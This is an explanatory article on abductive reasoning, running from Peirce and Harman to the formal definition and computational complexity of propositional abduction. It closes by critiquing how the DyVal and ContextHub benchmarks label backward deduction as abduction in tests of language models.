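# Abductive reasoning in language models: inferring premises from an observed conclusion

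## Deduction, abduction and the rule "if A then B"

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor reasons this way when inferring a disease from a patient's symptoms, as does someone who finds wet grass in the morning and supposes that it rained overnight. The hypothesis may be false even if everything the reasoner started from is true, whereas the conclusion of a deductive inference must be true if its premises are. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction", and scholars have argued over its exact meaning ever since.

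Peirce treated abduction as a third kind of inference, alongside deduction and induction. Igor Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from induction by what the inference relies on. Induction can rely on statistics alone, as when someone who knows that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French infers that Louise, a Flemish college student, speaks both. Abduction can use frequencies too, but it also appeals to explanation. For example, a traveller who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the observations.

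In recent years computer scientists have built many tests of abduction for language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), the first survey of this work, reviews more than 60 papers and finds no agreed definition of the task. Salimi and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the century-old dispute among philosophers. But some of it comes from the logic of conditionals, and a single rule is enough to show how.

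### Four inferences from one rule

Take the rule "if it rained, the grass is wet". Logicians write it A → B. The antecedent, A, is "it rained", and the consequent, B, is "the grass is wet". Propositional logic treats whole statements like these as units, each either true or false, and the truth of the rule depends only on the truth of its two parts:

| A: it rained | B: the grass is wet | A → B |
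|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Only rain with dry grass breaks the rule. A reasoner who accepts the rule therefore strikes out that row and keeps the other three. Any further fact strikes out more rows, and an inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every row that remains. Suppose the reasoner now learns one more thing about the night or the lawn:

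| Further fact | Rows that remain | Result | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: it rained | rain and wet grass | B must be true | modus ponens (valid) |
| not-B: the grass is dry | no rain and dry grass | A must be false | modus tollens (valid) |
| B: the grass is wet | rain and wet grass; no rain and wet grass | A is undetermined | affirming the consequent (invalid) |
| not-A: it did not rain | no rain and wet grass; no rain and dry grass | B is undetermined | denying the antecedent (invalid) |

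Both invalid patterns fail because of the row with wet grass and no rain. A sprinkler is enough to make that row real.

Modus tollens runs backward, from the consequent to the antecedent, but its conclusion is certain, so it is called backward deduction here. A backward inference is abductive only if its conclusion is merely plausible.

In conversation, "if" often also means "only if". If we add the premise that nothing except rain wets this lawn, which is the rule B → A, wet grass without rain is no longer possible, and inferring rain from wet grass becomes an ordinary deduction. Solving a puzzle is also deduction when the puzzle lists the possible causes, states that the list is complete and rules out all but one.

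### Peirce's schema

The best-known statement of abduction is a three-step argument in Peirce's *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903). Someone observes a surprising fact, C. Some hypothesis, A, would make C "a matter of course" if it were correct. The observer therefore has "reason to suspect" that A is correct. Dellsén's *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (2024) gives an example from chemistry. Surprisingly, a burning object goes out at once in a vacuum. If burning is the combination of a substance with oxygen, as Antoine Lavoisier held, the flame would of course go out. So there is reason to suspect that Lavoisier was right.

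Peirce's C corresponds to B in the rule about rain. His premises are, in effect, A → C and C, and the conclusion concerns A, so the schema has the form of affirming the consequent. It avoids the fallacy because abduction asserts its conclusion, in Peirce's words, "only problematically or conjecturally". He held that a weak argument is still logical if it does not claim more strength than it has, and that most fallacies come from mistaking a weak but legitimate argument, usually an abduction, for a stronger one.

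He had drawn the idea from the syllogism. In a lecture manuscript of the same year, FromThePage's *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he described abduction as "the inference of the minor premiss from the major and the conclusion". In the lawn example, the major premise is the rule and the minor premise is that it rained. Deduction concludes from these two premises that the grass is wet, whereas abduction starts with the rule and the wet grass and proposes that it rained.

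The phrase "a matter of course" expresses a stronger connection than the truth-table conditional, in which A → B is true whenever B is true. If the grass is wet, then "if the moon is full, the grass is wet" is true, and so is every other conditional that ends in wet grass. If an explanation required only a true conditional, any statement would explain any observed fact. The reasoner must therefore have grounds for the rule other than the observation itself, which is why formal definitions of an abductive problem fix the background rules in advance. Even then, according to Douven in the encyclopedia's supplement *Peirce on Abduction* (2011), almost no philosopher of science today thinks a hypothesis explains a fact merely because it entails it.

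### Why a new fact can undo an abduction

Deduction is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate a conclusion that already follows. A new premise can only remove rows from a truth table, so a conclusion that is true in all the remaining rows stays true in them. Suppose a reasoner deduces that the grass is wet from a report of rain and the rule "if it rains, the grass is wet", then goes outside and finds the grass dry. Either the rule or the report was false, but the inference was still valid.

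Abduction is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can make a reasonable conclusion unreasonable even when every original premise is still true. In Douven's example, Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, but a friend now sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. Then the friend learns that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. The row and the jogging are still facts, but the inference to a reconciliation is no longer justified, because the new fact offers another reason for the joint run.

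The lawn example shows two ways this can happen. If the reasoner learns that the sprinkler ran all night, it may also have rained, but the wet grass is no longer much reason to think so. If the reasoner learns that the street is dry, and rain would have wetted the street too, then the reasoner can deduce by modus tollens that it did not rain, which refutes the hypothesis reached by abduction.

### Generating hypotheses and selecting among them

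Wet grass has many possible explanations, so a reasoner must think of candidates (generation) and choose among them (selection). Peirce's texts support both as the meaning of "abduction". Salimi and colleagues cite one passage that describes it as the process of "forming an explanatory hypothesis" and another that describes it as "choosing a hypothesis". His 1903 lectures divide in a similar way. In FromThePage's *Lowell Lecture VII*, abduction is the reasoning by which we "come to set up a hypothesis" after a surprise. In *Lowell Lecture VIII*, it covers "any mode or degree of acceptance" of a proposition because the facts would result from it.

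Dellsén reports that the standard interpretation of Peirce favours seeing abduction as generating hypotheses. An article in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, instead describes his abduction as a process that includes both generating hypotheses and selecting some for further scrutiny.

In 1958, Harry Frankfurt objected to the generation reading because the hypothesis A already appears in the schema's second premise, so anyone who works through the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Peirce had conceded the point, writing that nobody can conjecture A abductively until its whole content is present in that premise. The schema thus seems to describe how a reasoner accepts that a hypothesis they already have is worth investigating. Peirce's *Pragmatism* sets modest conditions for this, requiring that a hypothesis explain the facts and be open to experimental test.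 Douven observes that Peirce never wrote of a *best* explanation.

That notion comes from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. The chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes the central passage. Harman wrote that several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, so a reasoner must be able to reject the rivals before the inference is warranted. The reasoner then infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other. This is a much stronger conclusion than Peirce's "reason to suspect". Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, how much the hypothesis explains and how far it avoids ad hoc assumptions as grounds for judging which explanation is better, but he did not define any of these.

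Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, did the most to develop the idea. In his account, one stage produces a limited set of rival hypotheses and another picks the best of them. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, adds that the best hypothesis must also be good enough, since scientists sometimes accept none of the available explanations. He also distinguishes the "likeliest" explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct but explains almost nothing. "Something wetted the grass" has the same defect. Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, but he concedes that simplicity, an obvious ingredient of loveliness, has no uncontroversial analysis.

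Selection can also go wrong because nobody has thought of the true explanation. The top-ranked candidate is then only "the best of a bad lot", in Bas van Fraassen's phrase. Lipton's (1993) *Is the Best Good Enough?* reconstructs the argument from the premises that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of and that they have no reason to suppose a true theory is among them. Believing the top theory would then be like expecting Jones to win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain.

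Lipton replies that the premises conflict. Scientists use theories they already accept to rank new ones, so the ranking can be reliable only if most of the accepted theories are at least roughly true. But the accepted theories won earlier rankings, so true theories must have been turning up among the candidates. This reply works well for a mature science but less well for a single wet lawn, where the reasoner may just have forgotten about the sprinkler. The worry doesn't arise in a multiple-choice test, because its designers put the right answer on the list, so doing well on one is weak evidence that a model can generate the right answer itself.

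### Language models, and two tasks under one name

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a large body of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. To write an answer, the model adds one word or fragment at a time and takes the lengthened text as its next input. Researchers test a model by giving it a problem as text (the prompt), sometimes preceded by a few solved examples, and comparing its reply with a reference answer. A benchmark is a collection of such problems with a rule for scoring the replies.

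Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Users can ask for it in a prompt, and developers now train many models to produce it without being asked. It often helps on problems with several steps, because the model can use each intermediate result it has written to compute the next. However, it doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer, so a chain that looks sound does not prove that the model reasoned that way.

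Researchers apply the word "abductive" to two different tasks for language models. In one, the model has to find or choose a hypothesis that would explain an observation. In the other, the model receives some rules and the truth value of a conclusion, and has to work out whether a premise is true, false or undetermined (often labeled N/A in benchmarks). This looser usage has some precedent. *Abduction*, a Taylor & Francis reference entry, notes a generous sense of the term that covers any "backwards-chaining reasoning", with or without explanation.

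The rule "if it rained, the grass is wet" shows how abduction and deduction differ. If a model is told that the grass is wet, it should answer "it rained" when asked for an explanation, but "N/A" when asked whether "it rained" is true. If it is told that the grass is dry, it can deduce backward that "it rained" is false. But the rule doesn't explain why the grass is dry, because a sprinkler could have wet it even without rain.

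## What an abductive problem requires in propositional logic

A formal definition of an abductive problem fixes the guesses that count as well as the background rules. The theory, T, is the set of statements that the reasoner accepts, mostly rules. H is the set of permitted hypotheses, which computer scientists also call abducibles. M is the set of observations that need explaining. An explanation is a subset S of H that meets two conditions:

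- **Consistency:** at least one row of the truth table makes every statement in T and S true.
- **Entailment:** every row that makes all of T and S true also makes every observation in M true. Logicians write this T ∪ S ⊨ M.

Kakas, Kowalski and Toni begin their survey, *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, with these conditions and observe that Peirce's informal account did not state the consistency requirement.

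Checking whether the hypotheses entail the observation is ordinary deduction. The abductive part of the problem is finding a set of hypotheses S that passes this check.

### One problem, every subset

Let T contain three rules: rain → wet, sprinkler → wet and rain → clouds. Let H be {rain, sprinkler} and let M be {wet}. The four statements (rain, sprinkler, wet, clouds) give a truth table of 16 rows, and the three rules strike out eight of them. H has four subsets, and each one strikes out further rows:

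| S | Rows that remain | Rows with wet grass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } (assume nothing) | 8 | 6 | not an explanation |
| {rain} | 2 | 2 | minimal explanation |
| {sprinkler} | 3 | 3 | minimal explanation |
| {rain, sprinkler} | 1 | 1 | explanation, not minimal |

The empty set fails because two of its rows have dry grass. The other three subsets entail the observation. A hypothesis left out of S can still be true. Under {rain}, for example, the sprinkler is on in one of the two remaining rows and off in the other.

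An explanation is minimal if removing any of its hypotheses would leave the observation unexplained. {rain, sprinkler} is not minimal, since either hypothesis alone is enough. Testing for minimality only requires removing each hypothesis in turn and checking whether the others still entail the observation. Smaller subsets need no separate check because deduction is monotonic. If a subset entails the observation, every larger set that contains it does too. Removing a hypothesis also cannot make a consistent set inconsistent.

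A minimal explanation need not be the one with the fewest members. Suppose T also had the rule "if the hose was out and the tap was open, the grass is wet", and H included both conditions. Then {hose, tap} would be a minimal explanation with two members, even though {rain} has only one. Some benchmarks for language models add a preference for the shorter explanation, which this definition does not require.

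The choice of H also matters. If H included "the grass is wet", then {wet} would be a minimal explanation of wet grass. Kakas and colleagues want explanations to run from cause to effect. In their example, someone notices wet shoes. "The grass is wet" entails wet shoes, but they don't count it as a basic explanation, because rain or a sprinkler would explain the wet grass. They therefore allow as hypotheses only statements that are not the consequent of any rule, which keeps rain and the sprinkler and excludes wet grass and clouds.

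Some versions of the problem also let S contain negations. A reasoner who accepts "if nobody covered the lawn, dew wetted it" may want to assume that nobody covered the lawn. *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt, 2025) treats versions with and without negations separately because they can require different amounts of computation.

### What the sky can rule out

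Now add "there were no clouds" to T. Because rain → clouds is in T as well, no row makes both T and "it rained" true:

| S | Rows that remain | Rows with wet grass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | 3 | 2 | not an explanation |
| {rain} | 0 | 0 | inconsistent |
| {sprinkler} | 1 | 1 | minimal explanation |
| {rain, sprinkler} | 0 | 0 | inconsistent |

The zeros show why the definition needs the consistency condition. If no row remains, "every remaining row has wet grass" and "every remaining row has dry grass" are both true, because neither has a counterexample. An inconsistent set entails everything, so without this condition {rain} would still count as an explanation.

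Backward deduction from the clear sky and the rule rain → clouds proves that it did not rain. Abduction then selects {sprinkler}, the only explanation that H still allows, but this does not prove that the sprinkler was on. Given the wet grass and the clear sky, two rows remain, one with the sprinkler on and one with it off, because T does not exclude other causes such as dew or a neighbour with a bucket.

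It also matters whether the reasoner treats a fact as background or as something to explain:

| Information about the sky | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| none | {rain}, {sprinkler} |
| "no clouds" added to T | {sprinkler} |
| "clouds" added to T | {rain}, {sprinkler} |
| "clouds" added to M | {rain} |

A cloudy sky in T is accepted background and fits either hypothesis. If it is in M instead, it also needs an explanation, and rain is the only permitted hypothesis that entails it. A test that gives a model several facts therefore has to make clear which of them the model should explain.

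The first row of the table does not settle how to treat an unchecked prediction. If it rained, there were clouds, but perhaps nobody looked. The explanation {rain} still meets the consistency requirement. Kakas and colleagues describe a stricter proposal by Evans and Kakas, under which an explanation lacks corroboration if some of its consequences have not been observed. By that standard, someone who has not looked at the sky should not yet accept rain as the explanation, even though there is no evidence against it.

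### Completing the rules turns part of the task into deduction

The sprinkler remained undetermined because T says what is enough to wet the grass and does not say that nothing else could. Suppose we add the missing half, "the grass is wet only if it rained or the sprinkler was on". Together with the two original rules, this gives

wet ↔ (rain or sprinkler),

where ↔ means that the two sides are always true or false together. Logicians call this step predicate completion. It gathers all the rules with the same consequent and reads them as a full list of that consequent's causes.

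From wet grass, a reasoner can now deduce "it rained or the sprinkler was on". This deduction goes from an effect to its possible causes, and its conclusion is certain if the premises are true, but it leaves open which of the two happened. If the sky was clear, the reasoner can rule out rain by backward deduction and conclude that the sprinkler was on, which was only a hypothesis in the previous problem.

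*On the Relationship between Abduction and Deduction* (Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso, 1991) compares two definitions of abduction and proves them equivalent for a broad range of theories. The first looks for hypotheses that, added to the theory, entail the observation, as above. The second takes as the explanation whatever follows deductively from the observation and the completed theory.

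Kakas and colleagues illustrate the method with a bicycle. Broken spokes or a flat tyre make a wheel wobble, and a punctured tube or a leaky valve makes a tyre flat. The completed theory is:

- wobbly wheel ↔ (broken spokes or flat tyre)
- flat tyre ↔ (punctured tube or leaky valve)

Starting from a wobbly wheel, the reasoner deduces "broken spokes or flat tyre", then replaces "flat tyre" with its causes to get "broken spokes or punctured tube or leaky valve". Each of the three alternatives is a minimal explanation, so one deduction produces the whole list.

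Abduction is still uncertain, because the proof assumes that the list of causes is complete, and that assumption is often false. If the theory gains the rule dew → wet, the old completion must be dropped, and the proof about the sprinkler no longer holds. Completing every rule mechanically can also produce absurd conclusions. The only rule in T about clouds is rain → clouds, so its completion is "there are clouds only if it rains", from which a reasoner could deduce rain on every overcast day. The ordinary definition implicitly makes the same assumption, since {rain} was the only explanation of clouds in the table above. Console and colleagues consider it a benefit of their result that it makes such assumptions explicit.

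For a test of language models, the wording of a single premise can thus decide which kind of inference the test measures.

### Ranking explanations by probability

With no information about the sky, {rain} and {sprinkler} are both minimal explanations of wet grass, and the definition does not rank one above the other. A reasoner who thinks rain is more likely is using information outside T.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it rains on 30 per cent of nights and that the sprinkler runs on 20 per cent, independently of the rain. These are prior probabilities, the ones a reasoner has before seeing the lawn. Suppose also that nothing else wets the grass. Then the nights divide as follows:

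| What happened | Prior probability | Grass | Probability given wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain only | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | wet | 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55 |
| sprinkler only | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | wet | 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32 |
| both | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | wet | 0.06 / 0.44 ≈ 0.14 |
| neither | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | dry | 0 |

The grass is wet on 44 per cent of nights. To get the posterior probabilities, which take the observation into account, we discard the dry nights and divide the probability of each cause by 0.44. Rain has a posterior of 0.30 / 0.44, or about 0.68, and the sprinkler has 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45. These add up to more than 1 because both can happen on the same night.

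So rain is the better explanation here. But in a dry summer, when it rains on 5 per cent of nights and the sprinkler runs on 50 per cent, the grass is wet on 52.5 per cent of nights. The posterior is then 0.05 / 0.525, or about 0.10, for rain and 0.50 / 0.525, or about 0.95, for the sprinkler. The ranking has reversed, although the theory, the hypotheses and the observation are the same.

Bayes' theorem shows why logic cannot help here. For any explanation S,

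P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) / P(M).

An explanation S entails the observation M, so P(M | S) is 1 for every explanation. P(M) is also the same for all of them, so their posterior probabilities P(S | M) differ only because their priors P(S) differ. Explanations that meet the logical definition therefore rank in the same order before and after the observation.

The formula partly supports minimality. "It rained and the sprinkler was on" can never be more probable than "it rained", so adding an unnecessary hypothesis never makes an explanation more probable. But the formula does not always favor the explanation with fewer hypotheses. Suppose a burst pipe, which would also soak the lawn, has a prior of 0.001, while the hose being out and the tap being open are independent, with a prior of 0.2 each. The hose and tap together have a prior of 0.04, so this two-hypothesis explanation is 40 times as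 probable as the burst pipe alone.

With the same numbers, new information can also undo an abduction. If the reasoner learns that the sprinkler ran all night, the probability of rain drops from 0.68 to its prior of 0.30, because the sprinkler would have wetted the grass in any case. If the reasoner learns that the sky was clear, the probability of rain drops to 0 and that of the sprinkler rises to 1, which matches the deduction from the completed theory. Without the completion, the sprinkler remains uncertain even when it is the only permitted explanation. If dew or something else wets the grass on 10 per cent of the nights with neither rain nor sprinkler, the sprinkler's probability given a clear sky and wet grass is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71.

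Kakas and colleagues describe David Poole's probabilistic Horn abduction, which builds such calculations into the logic. It attaches a probability to each hypothesis and groups the hypotheses into sets of alternatives, such as "rain" and "no rain", whose probabilities add up to 1. It also requires that no two rules for the same consequent apply at the same time. The lawn example breaks this requirement because rain and the sprinkler can occur on the same night, so adding 0.3 and 0.2 would count those nights twice. Replacing the sprinkler rule with "if it did not rain and the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" fixes the problem. Theories of this form correspond to Bayesian networks, the standard diagrams for reasoning about probabilities that depend on one another.

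### How much harder it is to find an explanation than to check one

A truth table with n statements has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a billion for 30 statements. Practical programs rarely write out the table, but no known method avoids this kind of growth on every problem. Computer scientists count a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

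NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability, for example, asks whether some row of the truth table makes every statement in a given set true, and such a row is the proof. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

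Entailment, by contrast, requires that *no* row make T true and M false. A single row that does so is a short proof that entailment fails, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that always exists when entailment holds. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP, and entailment in propositional logic is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

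Deduction is much easier when T is a Horn theory, in which each statement is a fact, a rule with one consequent and antecedents joined by "and", or a prohibition such as "not both A and B". The lawn rules and "no clouds" both qualify. A program can start from the known facts and keep, for each rule, a count of the antecedents not yet established. Whenever it establishes a statement, it lowers the count of every rule with that statement as an antecedent, and when a count reaches zero it establishes the consequent. It handles each occurrence of each statement once, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the theory. Eiter and Makino (2003), in *Abduction and the Dualization Problem*, cite this linear-time result as well known.

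Abduction adds a search to find out whether *there is* a subset S such that *every* row that makes T and S true also makes M true, with at least one such row. Checking a given S still requires solving an entailment problem. Problems of this "there is ... such that for every ..." form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe, again without proof, to be harder than both NP and coNP. In 1995 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved that deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. According to *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011), this holds even if every statement letter in T is either a permitted hypothesis or part of the observation.

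For Horn theories, checking a given S takes linear time, so S can serve as a short proof and the problem falls into NP. It is also NP-complete. To see why, take a small satisfiability problem: find truth values for x, y and z that meet the requirements "x or y", "not-x or z" and "not-y or not-z". We can translate it into abduction as follows:

1. For each letter, put two hypotheses in H, such as "x is true" and "x is false", and add to T a prohibition against both.
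2. For each requirement, add a rule from every choice that meets it. "x is true" → "requirement 1 met" is one, and "y is true" → "requirement 1 met" is another.
3. Add the rule that if all three requirements are met, the problem is solved.
4. Make "the problem is solved" the observation.

An explanation must choose enough truth values to meet every requirement without making any variable both true and false. For example, {x is true, y is false, z is true} is an explanation. The same construction works for any satisfiability problem, so a fast program for Horn abduction could also solve satisfiability quickly. The construction uses only Horn statements and its rules contain no cycles, so the problem remains NP-complete for acyclic Horn theories.

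| Question | Any propositional theory | Horn theory |
|---|---|---|
| Does T entail M? | coNP-complete | linear time |
| Does a given S explain M? | one satisfiability test and one entailment test | linear time |
| Does any subset of H explain M? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

### Where abduction is easy

That translation relies mainly on the prohibitions in step 1. If T consists only of facts and rules (a definite Horn theory) and the hypotheses are all positive, every set of hypotheses is consistent with T. A program can then assume everything in H at once and check whether the observation follows. If it does not, no explanation exists. If it does, the program can try removing each hypothesis in turn, keeping only those the observation still depends on. This produces a minimal explanation after at most one further check per hypothesis.

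This procedure quickly decides whether an explanation exists. Kakas and colleagues state that abduction is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for theories of this kind, which cannot be true of that question but is true of a more specific one. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl proved that deciding whether a particular hypothesis belongs to some minimal explanation is NP-complete for definite theories. For a doctor, deciding whether lupus could be part of a minimal explanation of the symptoms is harder than deciding whether anything could explain them.

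Selman and Levesque (1990), in *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, similarly found that a program can quickly generate some non-trivial explanations, but that generating even one from a prescribed set of hypotheses H is NP-hard, as is deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis. Eiter and Makino note that the problem becomes tractable again if H contains every statement and its negation. One reason is that the definition then lets the observation explain itself.

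According to *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction*, abduction takes polynomial time if each statement in T connects at most two letters and the observation is simple enough, for instance a single letter. The lawn theory meets this condition, with or without "no clouds". The completion does not, because "wet only if rain or sprinkler" connects three letters. That statement is not Horn either, because its consequent contains an "or". Completion thus replaces a search for hypotheses with a harder kind of deduction.

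Listing every explanation can be slow because there are so many. If a patient has ten symptoms and each has two possible causes of its own, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal explanations, one for each way of choosing a cause per symptom. With 30 symptoms there are more than a billion. A reasoner who wants the most probable explanation therefore cannot always list all the candidates and compare them.

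### What worst-case results mean for small problems

These classifications describe how the work grows with problem size in the worst case. They do not make a problem with three rules hard. The simplest method is to test each subset of H, with one consistency test and one entailment test per observation. For the lawn, that is four subsets with two tests each, or eight tests, where a deduction would take one. With ten hypotheses and one observation, it is 2,048 tests, which is a lot to write out by hand or in a chain of thought, but a computer would finish immediately.

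A typical problem can be much easier than the worst case. Satisfiability is NP-complete in general, but solvers handle many large practical problems. Lagerkvist and colleagues make the same point about abduction, and they give the first algorithms to beat exhaustive search on a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. In one of their cases, where each condition in T requires exactly one of its letters to be true, the number of steps grows like 2 to the power n/2 instead of 2ⁿ, so 40 letters take roughly a million steps instead of a trillion. They show that such savings are unlikely for other theories. If every clause has up to four letters and hypotheses may be negated, no algorithm can do substantially better than 2ⁿ steps unless a widely used conjecture about satisfiability is false.

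A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so its total computation grows polynomially with the size of the problem if the length of its answers does. Unless P equals NP, such a model must get some large Horn abduction problems wrong, however well it is trained. This limit doesn't apply to Horn deduction, which can be solved in linear time.

Researchers rarely give models problems of that size. With a handful of rules, a model can complete the whole search in a short chain of thought, so a wrong answer is not evidence that it ran into a complexity barrier. A test can also remove the search by supplying one hypothesis and asking whether it would explain the observation. The model then only has to assume the hypothesis, apply the rules forward and look for a contradiction, which is all deduction.

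## DyVal and ContextHub: recovering a premise's truth value from the conclusion

DyVal and ContextHub are closely related benchmarks that include both deductive and "abductive" problems. In a deductive problem, the model works out the truth value of the conclusion from the truth values of the premises, while in an abductive problem, it works out the truth value of one premise from the truth value of the conclusion.

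*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program that generates new problems on demand, to keep models from scoring well on questions they had already seen in training. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) used this program to build ContextHub, which presents each problem both in meaningless letters and in everyday sentences.

### How the program builds a problem

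DyVal arranges statements in a tree, with the final conclusion (the root) at the top and the basic premises (the leaves) at the bottom. For every statement above the leaves, DyVal picks AND, OR or NOT at random and makes the statement the consequent of a rule. If C stands above A and B and DyVal picks OR, the rule is "(A or B) → C". NOT takes a single statement, as in "(not A) → C". A tree's depth is its number of levels, so a tree of depth 2 contains one rule. Its width is the number of statements that AND or OR can join.

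In a deductive problem, the program gives each leaf a random truth value, and the model must determine the value of the root. In an abductive problem, the program gives the root a random truth value, and the model must determine the value of a randomly chosen leaf. The model must answer True, False or N/A.

Zhu and colleagues state the rule for abductive problems in the prompt. Given A → B, "if B is false, then A is false", and if B is true, A remains undetermined. The first part is modus tollens, and the second rules out affirming the consequent. Here A is the whole antecedent, which may contain AND, OR or NOT, so the model also has to work out what a false antecedent implies for its parts.

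One of the problems that Zhu and colleagues print reads, in their letters:

- (aaa or aab) → aac
- (not aac) → aad
- aad is false. What is the value of aab?

It takes three steps to solve:

1. The consequent aad is false, so its antecedent, "not aac", is false.
2. If "not aac" is false, aac is true.
3. aac is the consequent of the other rule. Because it is true, that rule leaves "aaa or aab" undetermined.

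The answer is N/A because two rows of the truth table fit everything given. If aaa is false, aac is true and aad is false, both rules hold whether aab is true or false.

A ContextHub problem leads to a definite answer:

- (wqeq or mnze) → zkx
- (not ttjmx) → kottz
- (kottz or zkx) → pofk
- pofk is false. What is the value of ttjmx?

Again we start from the root:

1. pofk is false, so "kottz or zkx" is false.
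2. An "or" statement is false only if both parts are false, so kottz is false.
3. kottz is the consequent of the second rule, so "not ttjmx" is false.
4. ttjmx is therefore true.

The solution doesn't use the first rule. In general, only the rules on the path between the root and the chosen leaf matter, and the rest are distractions.

ContextHub also states this problem in words. If a prior probability is not uniform, it expresses existing beliefs. If it expresses existing beliefs or someone calculates a posterior, there is enough information to update the probabilities. The model is told that the posterior does not provide an improved estimate and must determine whether the prior is uniform. This version is less precise than the one in letters because it uses two phrases, "enough information to update" and "an improved estimate", for the same statement, pofk.

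### The six easiest cases

A tree of depth 2 and width 2 has one rule, and the rule can use any of three operations. The root can be true or false, which makes six abductive problems. Hua and colleagues use these six as the templates for ContextHub's easiest abductive level. Their answers follow from the stated rule:

| Rule | C is false | C is true |
|---|---|---|
| (A or B) → C | A is **False**, because both parts of a false "or" are false | **N/A** |
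| (A and B) → C | **N/A**, because either part could be the false one | **N/A** |
| (not A) → C | A is **True** | **N/A** |

The dataset *contexthub c3ot*, which contains worked answers to ContextHub-style problems, treats the less obvious cases in the same way. When "aaa and aab" is false, its answer for aab is N/A. It also has an everyday example of the NOT rule, in which the favorite horse does not have an advantage if the track is not muddy. Given that "the favorite does not have an advantage" is false, the track must be muddy.

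Four of the six answers are N/A, one is True and one is False. A program that ignored the question and always answered N/A would therefore get 4/6, or 67 per cent, of them right. Accuracy rewards this strategy because it counts every problem equally. Hua and colleagues instead report an average F1 score, which gives each label a score of its own. For a given label,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of times the model correctly gave the label, FP is the number of times it gave the label wrongly, and FN is the number of times it should have given the label but did not. For the program that always answers N/A:

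- **N/A:** TP = 4, FP = 2 and FN = 0, so F1 = 8/10 = 0.80.
- **True:** TP = 0, so F1 = 0.
- **False:** TP = 0, so F1 = 0.

The three F1 scores average about 0.27, so the program's strategy shows up in average F1 but not in accuracy. But Hua and colleagues also call their score "weighted". If they weight each label by how often it occurs, the same program scores about 0.53.

The ContextHub paper says the data were balanced so that True, False and N/A have equal counts. At the easiest abductive level, this cannot be right if the answers follow the stated rule. Under that rule, the answer is N/A for four of the six templates, True for one and False for one. Each template has 60 versions, so 240 of the 360 answers would be N/A, 60 True and 60 False.

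The deductive problems cannot be balanced either. Every rule in these trees concludes that something is true, and according to the prompt a false antecedent leaves the consequent undetermined, so the root of a deductive problem can be True or N/A but never False. The easiest level has ten deductive templates, one for each combination of input truth values: four for OR, four for AND and two for NOT. Five have the answer True and five N/A. The deductive and abductive halves therefore have different mixes of answers, and a model that favors one label can score differently on them for reasons unrelated to the direction of reasoning.

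### Why these problems test backward deduction

In the lawn example, the right answer to "did it rain?" under these benchmarks' rules would be False if the grass is dry and N/A if it is wet.

Peirce had in mind cases like wet grass, where a true observation needs explaining. A model that suspected rain and answered True would be marked wrong.

The same is true of larger trees. If the root is true, every other consequent in the tree can be true as well. Every rule then holds whatever values the leaves have, because a conditional with a true consequent is true. A true root therefore doesn't determine the value of any leaf, and the answer is N/A at every level of difficulty.

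The same argument shows that no assignment of truth values to the leaves explains a false root. An explanation must entail the observation, but whatever values the leaves have, every consequent, including the root, could still be true.

Backward deduction finds what is necessary for the observation, whereas abduction looks for something sufficient to produce it. In the ContextHub problem above, the answer is that ttjmx is true, which must hold if pofk is false. But ttjmx being true does not make pofk false, since pofk could be true for some other reason. In these benchmarks, no choice of leaf values could explain the observations that have definite answers, and every observation that a reasoner could explain has the answer N/A.

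The 2024 version of ContextHub defines abductive logic as starting with an observation and working out the truth value of the premises. The 2025 version has a definition similar to the one in DyVal, where Zhu and colleagues write that the task aims "to hypothesize the most likely cause or explanation". The 2024 definition is more accurate because neither benchmark supplies probabilities or other grounds for ranking causes.

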